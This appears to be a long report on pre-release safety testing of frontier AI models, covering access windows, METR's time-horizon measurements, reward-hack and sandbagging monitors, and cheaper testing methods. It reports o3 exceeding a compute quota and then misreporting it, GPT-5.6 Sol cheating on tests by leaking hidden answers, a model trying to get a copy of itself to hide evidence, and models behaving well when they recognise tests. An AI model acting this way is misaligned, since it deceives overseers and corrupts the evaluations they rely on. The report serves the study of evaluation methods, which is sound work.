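The testing periods Anthropic disclosed for late 2025 were also short. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November and ending about four days before the launch on 24 November. CAISI had one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (attacking a model's safeguards).

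Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. UK AISI had three working days with it and CAISI again had a week. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme, received a first checkpoint on 24 January, 12 days before the launch, and a second on 26 January. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than 12 days.

Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic explained in the system card that further experiments would have taken Apollo significant time to develop. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the card, attributes the lack of meaningful results to the model's high awareness that it was being tested. The two explanations are compatible, because this awareness made the existing tests uninformative and the window was too short to build better ones.

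Apollo's tests depend on the model believing the situation is real. In one test, o3 had 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. A model that recognises such a scenario as a test may follow the rules for that reason alone, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in real use.

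If a model recognises some scenarios as tests, making up for this by running more of them can take many times as many. Suppose a model would misbehave in 30% of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none, nine scenarios without misbehaviour rule out that rate at 95% confidence. If it recognises 90%, it misbehaves in only 3% of all scenarios, and the evaluator needs 99 without misbehaviour. If it recognises every scenario, no number is enough, and the evaluator has to make the scenarios more realistic or find other evidence, such as the model's internal workings.

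Anthropic also knew that evaluation awareness was a problem, and the abstract of its system card lists it among the subjects of its alignment assessment, alongside reward hacking and sabotage. Outside evidence was also becoming more valuable, because some of Anthropic's tests no longer gave clear answers. With one experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 sped up a program 427-fold, above the test's threshold of 100-fold. The same commentary notes that Anthropic based its judgement of the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process was breaking down.

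SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, according to the system card OpenAI released that month. If the team divided its time equally, it had about four days for each checkpoint.

### Access windows and unfinished work

METR's access to GPT-5 came closest to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most such tests. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model launched on 7 August.

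A longer window would have helped METR most with the o1 models and o3, where staff expected further gains from elicitation. Evaluators named low spending as a limit only in the institutes' two joint tests, and a higher message limit could have reduced that problem without adding many days. For Opus 4.6, Apollo needed both more time and tests that the model would not recognise. The table lists the tests in which evaluators named something they could not establish or tested a version that could differ from the released one.

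| Model | Evaluator | Access window | What remained open | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview | METR | 12 days and 6 days | An upper bound on ability | Time for elicitation |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Results with other agent designs and higher spending | Time and compute |
| o1 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | The ceiling of its cyber abilities | Time, compute and an early version with faulty tool use |
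| o1 | METR | Ended before the December 2024 release | An upper bound on ability | Time for elicitation and missing information on tool formats |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Whether results held for the released version | Early checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Scores with better scaffolds | Time for elicitation |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Whether the models hid abilities | Missing information on internal reasoning |
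| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Whether results held for the released version | Early checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Any formal assessment | Awareness of testing, then time for new experiments |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Whether results held for the released version | Two pre-release checkpoints |

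## What METR could not finish on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model specialised in programming. METR wanted to know whether this model, or one that OpenAI might build in the next six months, could make AI researchers work more than ten times as fast, or could acquire computing resources and keep itself running without human help. It regards either ability as a precursor to an AI takeover. METR concluded that both were unlikely, but it only partly completed several of its checks and used other evidence to fill the gaps.

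### Eleven days in November

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR receives a version of it with readable reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 November | A second checkpoint arrives, also with a readable version |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
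| 12 November | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

The warning came eight days into the test and two days before the preliminary report. METR was able to collect its main results after the warning because the attempts in its suite are short. An evaluator with seven-day attempts, like those on Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard, would have had to report on a possibly faulty version or miss the reporting date.

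In the first week, METR used attempts with the early checkpoint to look for broken tasks and to add to its small sample of very long tasks. It posted the model's time horizon on its public page on 19 November.

### A horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes

METR's suite then had 170 tasks. Ninety came from HCAST, METR's collection of 189 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. The rest came from RE-Bench and a set of very short software tasks. METR used less than half of HCAST because many of the other tasks had not yet passed its quality checks, not as a shortcut for this model. It added 73 of them to the suite in January 2026.

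METR reviewed 385 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about four per task. That is too few to judge performance on any single task, but METR estimates a time horizon from all the attempts together.

Each attempt could use 32 million tokens, the highest budget METR had ever set. Part of the increase only made up for the scaffold using more tokens per action, because OpenAI's interface did not let it request several answers in one call. The model's success rate rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, and METR concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help. UK AISI's cyber tests, by contrast, showed gains up to 50 million tokens. At $1 per million tokens, about the rate in those cyber tests, 385 attempts using the full budget would cost about $12,300.

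GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours and 17 minutes three months earlier. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 for GPT-5. Both results fit the trend METR had measured in earlier models.

### Gaps in the test

METR ran the model mainly in its own scaffold for long tasks. It also tried Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, and a simple scaffold with context compaction, but infrastructure problems kept it from running these on exactly the same tasks as its own scaffold. Both seemed to do worse, and Codex gave a time horizon below an hour. The size of that gap is uncertain because the choice of tasks can move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*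 (2026). METR had also refined the compaction scaffold much less than its own, so better tuning might have raised the result. Still, METR thought it unlikely that a different scaffold would change its conclusions.

A model's written reasoning can reveal whether it is sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts with readable reasoning. Of these, 31 came from RE-Bench (11 of them from the early checkpoint), 20 from tests of a model's ability to plan sabotage, and 30 from scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail or harm someone. None came from HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks.

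METR's rule on data retention probably explains this. METR uses its private tasks only with providers that keep no copy of the requests, and OpenAI offered the readable version without that guarantee. METR could still run the RE-Bench tasks because they are all public. A longer access window would not have changed OpenAI's data-retention terms.

METR found no sandbagging in these transcripts. Its software flagged seven transcripts, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. The same software caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial. At that detection rate, finding no sandbagging in 31 RE-Bench transcripts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with sandbagging in up to 12% of attempts. This bound assumes that a sandbagging model writes down its intention.

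METR also had two tasks that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. In one, the agent writes a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and in the other it builds a text adventure game from a specification. Staff had to score the results by hand. METR ran the final checkpoint twice on each task and the early one three times, and all ten attempts failed. GPT-5 had also failed every attempt, though GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made clearly more progress in one attempt at the stargazing program.

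Five failures at one task rule out little, but ten failures across the two tasks are more informative. A model with a 20-hour horizon should succeed at about half of such attempts, so it would fail all ten about one time in a thousand. At its measured horizon, the model should succeed at about 16% of them, so it would fail all ten about one time in six. These estimates assume that the attempts are independent and that the two tasks are typical for their length, which nobody can judge from two examples.

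Staff also read many of the early checkpoint's failed attempts and found seven tasks with faults, such as ambiguous instructions or a need for tools the agent lacked. Without these tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because staff looked for faults only in failed attempts. Removing the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

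### Written assurances

METR filled some of these gaps by asking OpenAI about facts on which its conclusions depended. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR wrote that it had not verified these statements independently and assumed they were true.

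An evaluator cannot learn from a model's output how the developer trained it, so testing could not replace OpenAI's answers to some questions. The statement about elicitation also covers the kind of information METR had lacked with o1, when it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used. Asking the questions used little of the access window, since METR could test while OpenAI prepared its answers.

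However, an assurance covers only what the developer knows, and OpenAI might not have known the best way to use a model it had just finished. The word "drastically" also leaves room for techniques that improve performance moderately, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the launch. Outsiders cannot check all of METR's reasoning, because part of it relied on confidential information and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the teams' review concerned confidentiality and did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

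### Extrapolating the trend

To forecast the next six months, METR estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's past models and applied them to the range of possible horizons for the new one. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier, which raises the whole forecast. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting scenarios as its worst case, a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that most ways of doing this calculation would give less than 20 hours.

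METR then argued that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak to pose either danger. Agents do worse in messy real work than on METR's tasks, and speeding work up tenfold would require automating almost all of it. If a person must spend more than a tenth of the original working time checking an agent's code, the work cannot become ten times as fast.

The forecast depends on which suite is used to measure the trend. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on METR's old suite and 89 days on the suite it introduced in January 2026. Starting from 2 hours and 42 minutes, 180 days of growth would reach about 8.5 hours at the slower rate and 11 hours at the faster one.

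Two later Anthropic models came close to the worst case or passed it. METR measured time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. These results suggest that the worst case was less extreme than it looked. They do not refute the forecast, because it covered only OpenAI's models and the new suite gave some models longer horizons than the old one.

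The extrapolation was adequate in November because the model would have been far from a 20-hour horizon even if its true horizon was twice what METR measured. But extrapolation cannot predict a sudden break from the trend, and METR said it could not rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or a much larger training run.

### The automated monitor

METR checked for cheating more thoroughly than for the other problems. It used software based on GPT-5 to search all 385 attempts for reward hacks. The software flagged 27 attempts, and staff who read them confirmed 14. If two reviewers spent half an hour each on every attempt, reading the flagged ones would take 27 staff hours, compared with 385 for the full set.

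Those 14 attempts were fewer than 4% of the total, but counting them as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours and 48 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the upper end of the interval from 10 hours to 6.

The software had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models. If it did equally well here, it missed about one hack. Each confirmed hack moved the horizon by an average of less than five minutes, so METR could have missed several without changing its conclusion. The software may catch less than 95% of hacks by a model that cheats in unfamiliar ways. To get an upper limit, METR counted every hack as a success and removed the seven faulty tasks, which gave a horizon of 5 hours and 15 minutes, a level METR still considered far from dangerous.

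### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or over 270 hours

Seven months later, the result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was treated. METR (2026) published its summary of the test on 26 June 2026, before the model's general release. OpenAI had filled several gaps from earlier tests by giving METR the final checkpoint, a version described as "railfree", access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold and updated answers to METR's questions.

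METR started its usual measurement and found a higher cheating rate than in any public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for some tasks, the agent hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
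|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting hacks as successes raised the time horizon at least 23-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with less than 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

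All three ways of scoring an attempt in which the agent cheated have a flaw. Counting it as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the agent did not do. Leaving it out is neutral only if the agent cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. According to METR, leaving these attempts out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

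METR still assessed the risk of GPT-5.6 Sol, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not far beyond others in software and research, and did not believe the model could fully automate AI research.

The trend favours the lowest estimate. Going from 2 hours and 42 minutes in November to 11.3 hours in June implies a doubling every 106 days, close to METR's earlier rates, while going to 270 hours would imply a doubling about every 33 days. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite in between. More importantly, METR could compare its November measurement with the trend, but in June it used the trend to decide what the measurement probably should have been. Using the trend this way would hide the break from it that METR had warned about.

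### What was missing

METR does not mention a lack of money or time in its summary. More attempts with the same setup would probably have produced more cheating, because the agent would have found the same loopholes again. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect cheating rates, so a longer access window might have given staff time to reword the instructions and try again. But the new results would not have been directly comparable with those of earlier models.

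OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour. If a later model behaved better, though, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Tests of this kind could not settle that question, because checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, which could mean that it noticed less or that it did not mention what it noticed.

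### Why a few long tasks decide the result

An example with invented numbers shows how the estimate can jump from 11 to 270 hours. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If reviewers accept more attempts and the success rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 75%, the curve crosses 50% at 256 hours. No task in the example is longer than 16 hours, so the 256-hour estimate comes entirely from extending a nearly flat curve.

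A small share of the attempts is enough to cause this. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With six attempts at each task, reclassifying about 56 of the more than 1,300 attempts in the suite would change the success rate on those tasks by 30 percentage points.

The 31 tasks belong to Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026 because the old one had too few hard tasks. The table compares the two suites.

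| | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with humans | 6 | 5 |
| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| 95% interval | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The additional long tasks nearly halved the ratio of the interval's upper end to the estimate, from 4.4 to 2.3, but the improvement lasted only until the next strong model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost all of its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, and none takes more than 30.

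METR's estimates at the top of the range had become fragile by the time it tested Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for that model was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. It fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks whose text is public, almost entirely because this removed a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Joel Becker, a METR researcher, as saying that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20.

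Cheating makes the shortage of long tasks worse. If an agent cheats in most of the 30 attempts at the five longest tasks, the evaluator learns little about the range where the model's limit probably lies. Losing the same number of attempts would matter much less for an agent with a half-hour horizon, because the suite has many tasks around that length.

### The missing human times

For 26 of the 31 long tasks, METR has only researchers' estimates of how long a human would take. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Under METR's model of the errors, averaging the times of three people who complete a task narrows the factor of three to about 1.8.

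Errors in METR's estimates of task length inflate the time horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. METR averages only the times of people who finished, though a task that many people fail is probably harder than those times imply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Poor human data therefore distort a particular model's horizon, which a pre-release test has to establish, more than they distort the long-run trend.

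### The cost of longer tasks

Lee reports that METR pays human programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of twenty such tasks would cost $480,000 at that rate, or about $1.2 million at the $120 an hour that METR's human engineers cost. Attempts that people abandon partway through also cost money but don't produce a completion time.

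Timing people on the tasks METR already has would be cheap by comparison. If the 26 long tasks without human times take 12 hours on average, three successful attempts at each would cost about $47,000 at the minimum rate. Money is probably not the main reason the times are missing. METR explains that a task has no human time if METR asked nobody to attempt it, nobody chose it, or nobody succeeded. Lee expects recruitment to become even harder for tasks that last weeks, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

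Someone also has to invent the tasks, which Rein called the most expensive and difficult part of METR's measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doubted in March that colleagues at METR could build software tasks long enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year. Cotra guessed that agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on such tasks by then.

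METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a project of several weeks often has parts that they could do separately. Cotra wondered whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at that length.

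METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, almost ten months after Time Horizon 1.1. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) ends with the remark that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks, and the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the human times are still estimates, so METR extended its range mainly by accepting less certain task lengths, which was probably the only quick way to do it.

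### Who reads the results

Longer and more realistic tasks are also harder to score. METR's update includes open-ended tasks that a program cannot check. In one, the model designs an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and staff judge the result. Faisal reports that the staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

Hand scoring, like transcript review, uses up time in the access window. Scoring the ten attempts at long tasks in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test by hand was manageable. If each attempt took an hour to score, 1,000 attempts would occupy ten people for two and a half weeks.

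Cheating has a similar effect on tasks that a program does score. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test, the software that looks for cheating and deliberate underperformance flagged 7% of the attempts. If it flagged 25% in a full run of Time Horizon 1.1, with six attempts at each task, and each transcript took an hour to review, reviewers would need about 340 hours. METR says it has improved this software. Improvements can reduce false alarms, but reviewers still need to read the attempts that really are suspicious.

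Reviewers can establish by careful reading that the agent cheated, but not whether it could have solved the task honestly. To find out, staff would have to close the loophole and run the task again. METR made repairs like this for Time Horizon 1.1, when it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, often because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. A repaired task is in effect a new one, so older models need new attempts too. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its old list, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

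## Ways to learn as much from fewer and shorter attempts

METR's new suite needs longer attempts, more human scoring and new runs of older models, all of which add expense and time. Researchers have proposed getting similar information from less work by running fewer tasks, setting budgets more carefully, testing long tasks in stages, stopping once the outcome is clear, or reusing results that someone else has paid for. Most of these proposals save money, but few make testing faster. Several also work worst for rare dangerous abilities, which are a main reason for testing before release.

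### Keeping only the tasks that separate models

Evaluators can discard almost all of the questions in a question-answer test. Hugging Face describes an analysis of HELM, a suite of language tests from Stanford, in which 100 to 200 times less compute gave nearly the same ranking of models. Another method cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The best reduction Hugging Face found for agent tests was 2 to 3.5 times, and it found no general method for suites in which agents train models.

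The figure for agents comes from Ndzomga, who proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The idea comes from item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, one attempt gives this much information about the agent's ability:

I = p × (1 − p)

The value is highest, at 0.25, when the pass rate p is 50%. At a pass rate of 2% it is about 0.02, so an evaluator would need roughly 13 attempts at such a task to learn as much about the agent's general ability as from one attempt at a task with a 50% pass rate.

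Ndzomga tested the filter on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and on TerminalBench. He used some agents' results to choose tasks, then checked whether those tasks ranked the other agents correctly. Where the filter worked, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the ranking on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking on all tasks. On the six benchmarks with cost data, it would save about $450 of the $720 cost of testing a median agent.

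Agent suites shrink less than question-and-answer tests because they start small. The score on a 14,000-question test has a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points, which is far more precise than a ranking needs. A suite of 50 agent tasks has a standard error of up to seven points, and cutting it to 21 random tasks raises that to 11. Luck also affects a long attempt more than a single answer, and a new scaffold can change which tasks are hard for an agent. The filter doesn't shorten the remaining attempts, so it doesn't shorten a test whose duration depends on its longest attempt.

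### Why a good ranking can miss a dangerous ability

The filter preserves the order of agents much better than their scores. When Ndzomga used a subset to predict the full scores of agents in an unfamiliar scaffold, even the best method for each benchmark explained only 65% of the variation on average. He advises against using the filter for absolute claims about ability, which would include whether a model can attack a network.

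The filter also removes the tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed. This makes sense for ranking agents, because choosing only the hardest tasks gave the worst rankings of any method he tried. But a new dangerous ability is likely to appear first on those tasks. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, 20 of which no agent has solved. A new model solves three of the 20 and otherwise matches its predecessor. The two models would score the same on the filtered suite, and the evaluator would miss the three new successes, the results they would most want to know about.

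The filter also needs earlier results, and Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must complete the full suite before the selection is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. A sudden jump in ability can make the selection out of date, in which case he recommends running the full suite. Some suites, such as SciCode, have too few tasks of middling difficulty. Only four of SciCode's 65 tasks qualify.

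A pre-release evaluator could still use the filter for the routine part of a test, such as checking whether a new checkpoint differs from the last one, and put the savings toward the hardest tasks.

### Drawing a whole capability curve from one set of attempts

An evaluator can measure how success depends on the token budget by running every attempt with the largest budget and recording how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. An attempt that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 20 million. If the budgets double from 1 million to 64 million, separate tests at each one could use up to 127 million tokens per task. A single set of attempts could use up to 64 million and would give success rates at the same seven budgets.

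In a survey of ways to measure agents, METR warns that the two methods agree only if the agent behaves the same way whatever its budget. A person with a week for a task plans differently from one with a day, and an agent that knows its limit may too. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

AISI proposes that evaluators report the whole curve of performance against budget, especially when performance is still rising at the largest budget, because the final score is then only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve help in judging risk, since the high end shows what well-funded users could achieve and the low end shows what people with little money could do. They also warn that a curve can flatten because of a limit on turns or time rather than a limit of the model. Evaluators should therefore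 publish every other limit in the setup with the curve.

### Cost per success

A curve also shows which budget is the most economical. METR's survey describes a measure from Erol and colleagues (2025), which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

cost per success = C / p

This is the expected cost of retrying until an attempt succeeds. The table gives an invented example for a single task, assuming that tokens cost $1 per million and every attempt uses its whole budget. The last column shows the chance of at least one success for a total of $200.

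| Cap in tokens | Success rate | Cost per success | Attempts for $200 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1% | $500 | 40 | 33% |
| 10 million | 10% | $100 | 20 | 88% |
| 20 million | 30% | $67 | 10 | 97% |
| 40 million | 40% | $100 | 5 | 92% |
| 100 million | 45% | $222 | 2 | 70% |

Cost per success is lowest with a cap of 20 million tokens. With a smaller cap, most attempts end before the agent has done the necessary work. With a larger one, the evaluator pays to continue long attempts that have gone wrong, when starting again would be better. Attempts capped at 20 million tokens can also run in parallel, so the cheapest plan here takes a fifth as long as the plan with the largest cap.

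The figure also gives safety evaluators an estimate of what a misuser would have to pay. But it is undefined until the agent succeeds at least once, and on the most dangerous tasks the agent often never does. Evaluators also cannot find the budget at which the figure is lowest without testing larger budgets. Finally, retrying only helps a user who can recognise a success.

### Minimum informative budgets

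AISI is working on a standard for how large a token budget must be, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". The idea is to raise the budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. A failure above that budget is evidence about the model, but below it the agent may only have run out of tokens.

However, an evaluator has to run a model past the point where it stops improving to confirm that it has stopped, so the first test of each new model saves nothing. The savings would come when the same evaluator later tests another checkpoint or scaffold.

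An evaluator could also set each task's token budget from the time a skilled human needs, which AISI calls a useful predictor of token use. At roughly 1.5 million tokens per human hour, the rate estimated earlier from AISI's cyber range, a tenfold margin would give a one-hour task 15 million tokens and a ten-hour task 150 million. A flat cap of 50 million would give the short task more than it needs and the long one too little. The wide margin allows for tasks that fall far from AISI's trend. AISI has tested that trend only in cyber and software work.

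### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

In July 2026, AISI listed as an open question whether low-budget runs can predict performance at a high budget, and said it was developing methods for this. The simplest method would be to extend the curve of success rate against token budget. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 70 tasks, and 5% of the attempts succeed within 2 million tokens and 16% within 8 million. If the success rate keeps rising by 5.5 percentage points per doubling, it will reach about 30% at 50 million tokens, and the evaluator will have used about a fifth of the tokens that the full test would use.

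Even if the trend continues, chance alone puts the 95% interval at about 23% to 38%, assuming the attempts are independent. The larger risk is that the curve changes shape. In AISI's tests, some models stalled at a certain step while others kept improving, and their curves can look alike at small budgets. Short runs also provide little information about tasks that take many tokens to complete. No model finished AISI's range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have found no complete successes to extrapolate from. Partial progress through the range's 32 steps would be a better basis for a forecast.

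### Testing a long task in stages

Another approach divides a long task into stages, tests each one separately, and multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method in a 2024 paper to test for dangerous abilities that agents rarely show. Evaluators first define the stages, then prepare a starting state for each one in which the earlier work is already complete. They either write that work themselves or copy it from a successful attempt. The agent then tries each stage several times.

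Suppose a task has three stages, each with a 20% success rate. The overall rate is 0.8%. An evaluator who runs 150 full attempts expects 1.2 successes and has a 30% chance of seeing none. The standard error of the estimate, relative to its true value, is

√((1 − p) / (n × p)) = √(0.992 / 1.2) ≈ 91%

With 50 attempts at each of the three stages, the relative error is

√((1 + 0.8 / (50 × 0.2))³ − 1) ≈ 51%

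The error is a little over half as large for the same number of attempts, and each attempt covers only a third of the task. It would take about 480 full attempts to be as precise.

The stages can also run at the same time, so this is one of the few proposals that shorten the wait. If someone could split the 19-day MirrorCode attempt into three equal stages, it would take a little over six days and fit into a two-week access window. Staff would prepare the halfway states in the weeks before access begins, but they would need to understand the task well enough to make those states convincing.

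### The bias in stage estimates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested whether multiplying the success rates of a task's stages gives the success rate of full attempts. They chose ten multi-step tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark, because each step depends on the one before. For each task, GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo made 100 full attempts and 100 attempts at every stage.

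The method worked well when a full attempt counted as successful only if the agent completed every stage in the prescribed order. The true success rate then fell outside the 97.5% interval for one of ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as in real use, the method underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten.

The agents had found other routes to the answer. Multiplying the stages' success probabilities gives the chance of success along one planned route, but every other route adds to the true rate. In a crossword, for example, an agent can fill in the words in many orders. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow with complex work such as debugging, where several starting points may be equally good. This is a problem for pre-release tests, because the method would save the most on long, complex tasks, where an underestimate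 could be dangerous.

Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method for tasks that the agent fails even with stages. At each step, a human expert chooses among several suggestions from the model, ranked by how likely the model is to produce them. Choosing suggestion number i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 / (i × (i + 1)), so choosing even the top suggestion halves it. An agent whose top suggestion was right at every step of a five-step task would get an estimate of 1 in 32. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on all tasks, and that its estimates had little relation to the true rates.

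Prepared states can also cause the opposite error, making an agent look more capable than it is. A tidy state written by an expert may be easier to continue from than the agent's own, which would still contain its mistakes.

### What a record of failures at every stage proves

In one of Google DeepMind's tests, two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. Phuong and colleagues estimated that the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. But after release, an agent can try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts an agent with these test results could make if its overall chance of completing the task must stay below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

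The number of attempts in the record depends on whether a failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Each try at a single stage counts as one attempt. If the agent has to start over after a failure, the record covers at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the stages it has finished, it needs only four successes in total, and the record covers ten attempts.

Agents often keep their progress after a failed attempt, because files stay on a disk and a stolen password keeps working. Saved progress increases the number of tests needed, and the increase grows with the number of attempts. To show a risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed stage tests if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if none does. Running 16 million tests is not feasible, so a safety case for an agent that can save its work would have to rely partly on other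 evidence, such as limits on how often users can try.

These figures also assume that the agent can't skip a stage or take another route, and that its success rates are no higher in real use than when it starts from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the stage tests do not check these assumptions. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that the first assumption often fails.

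### Ending an attempt when its outcome is clear

Some attempts continue long after their result is settled. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes an agent that fixed a software bug at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. The paper's program estimates the chances of success and failure after every step, using signs such as repeated edits, error messages and test results. When either estimate passes a threshold, the program stops the attempt and records the predicted result.

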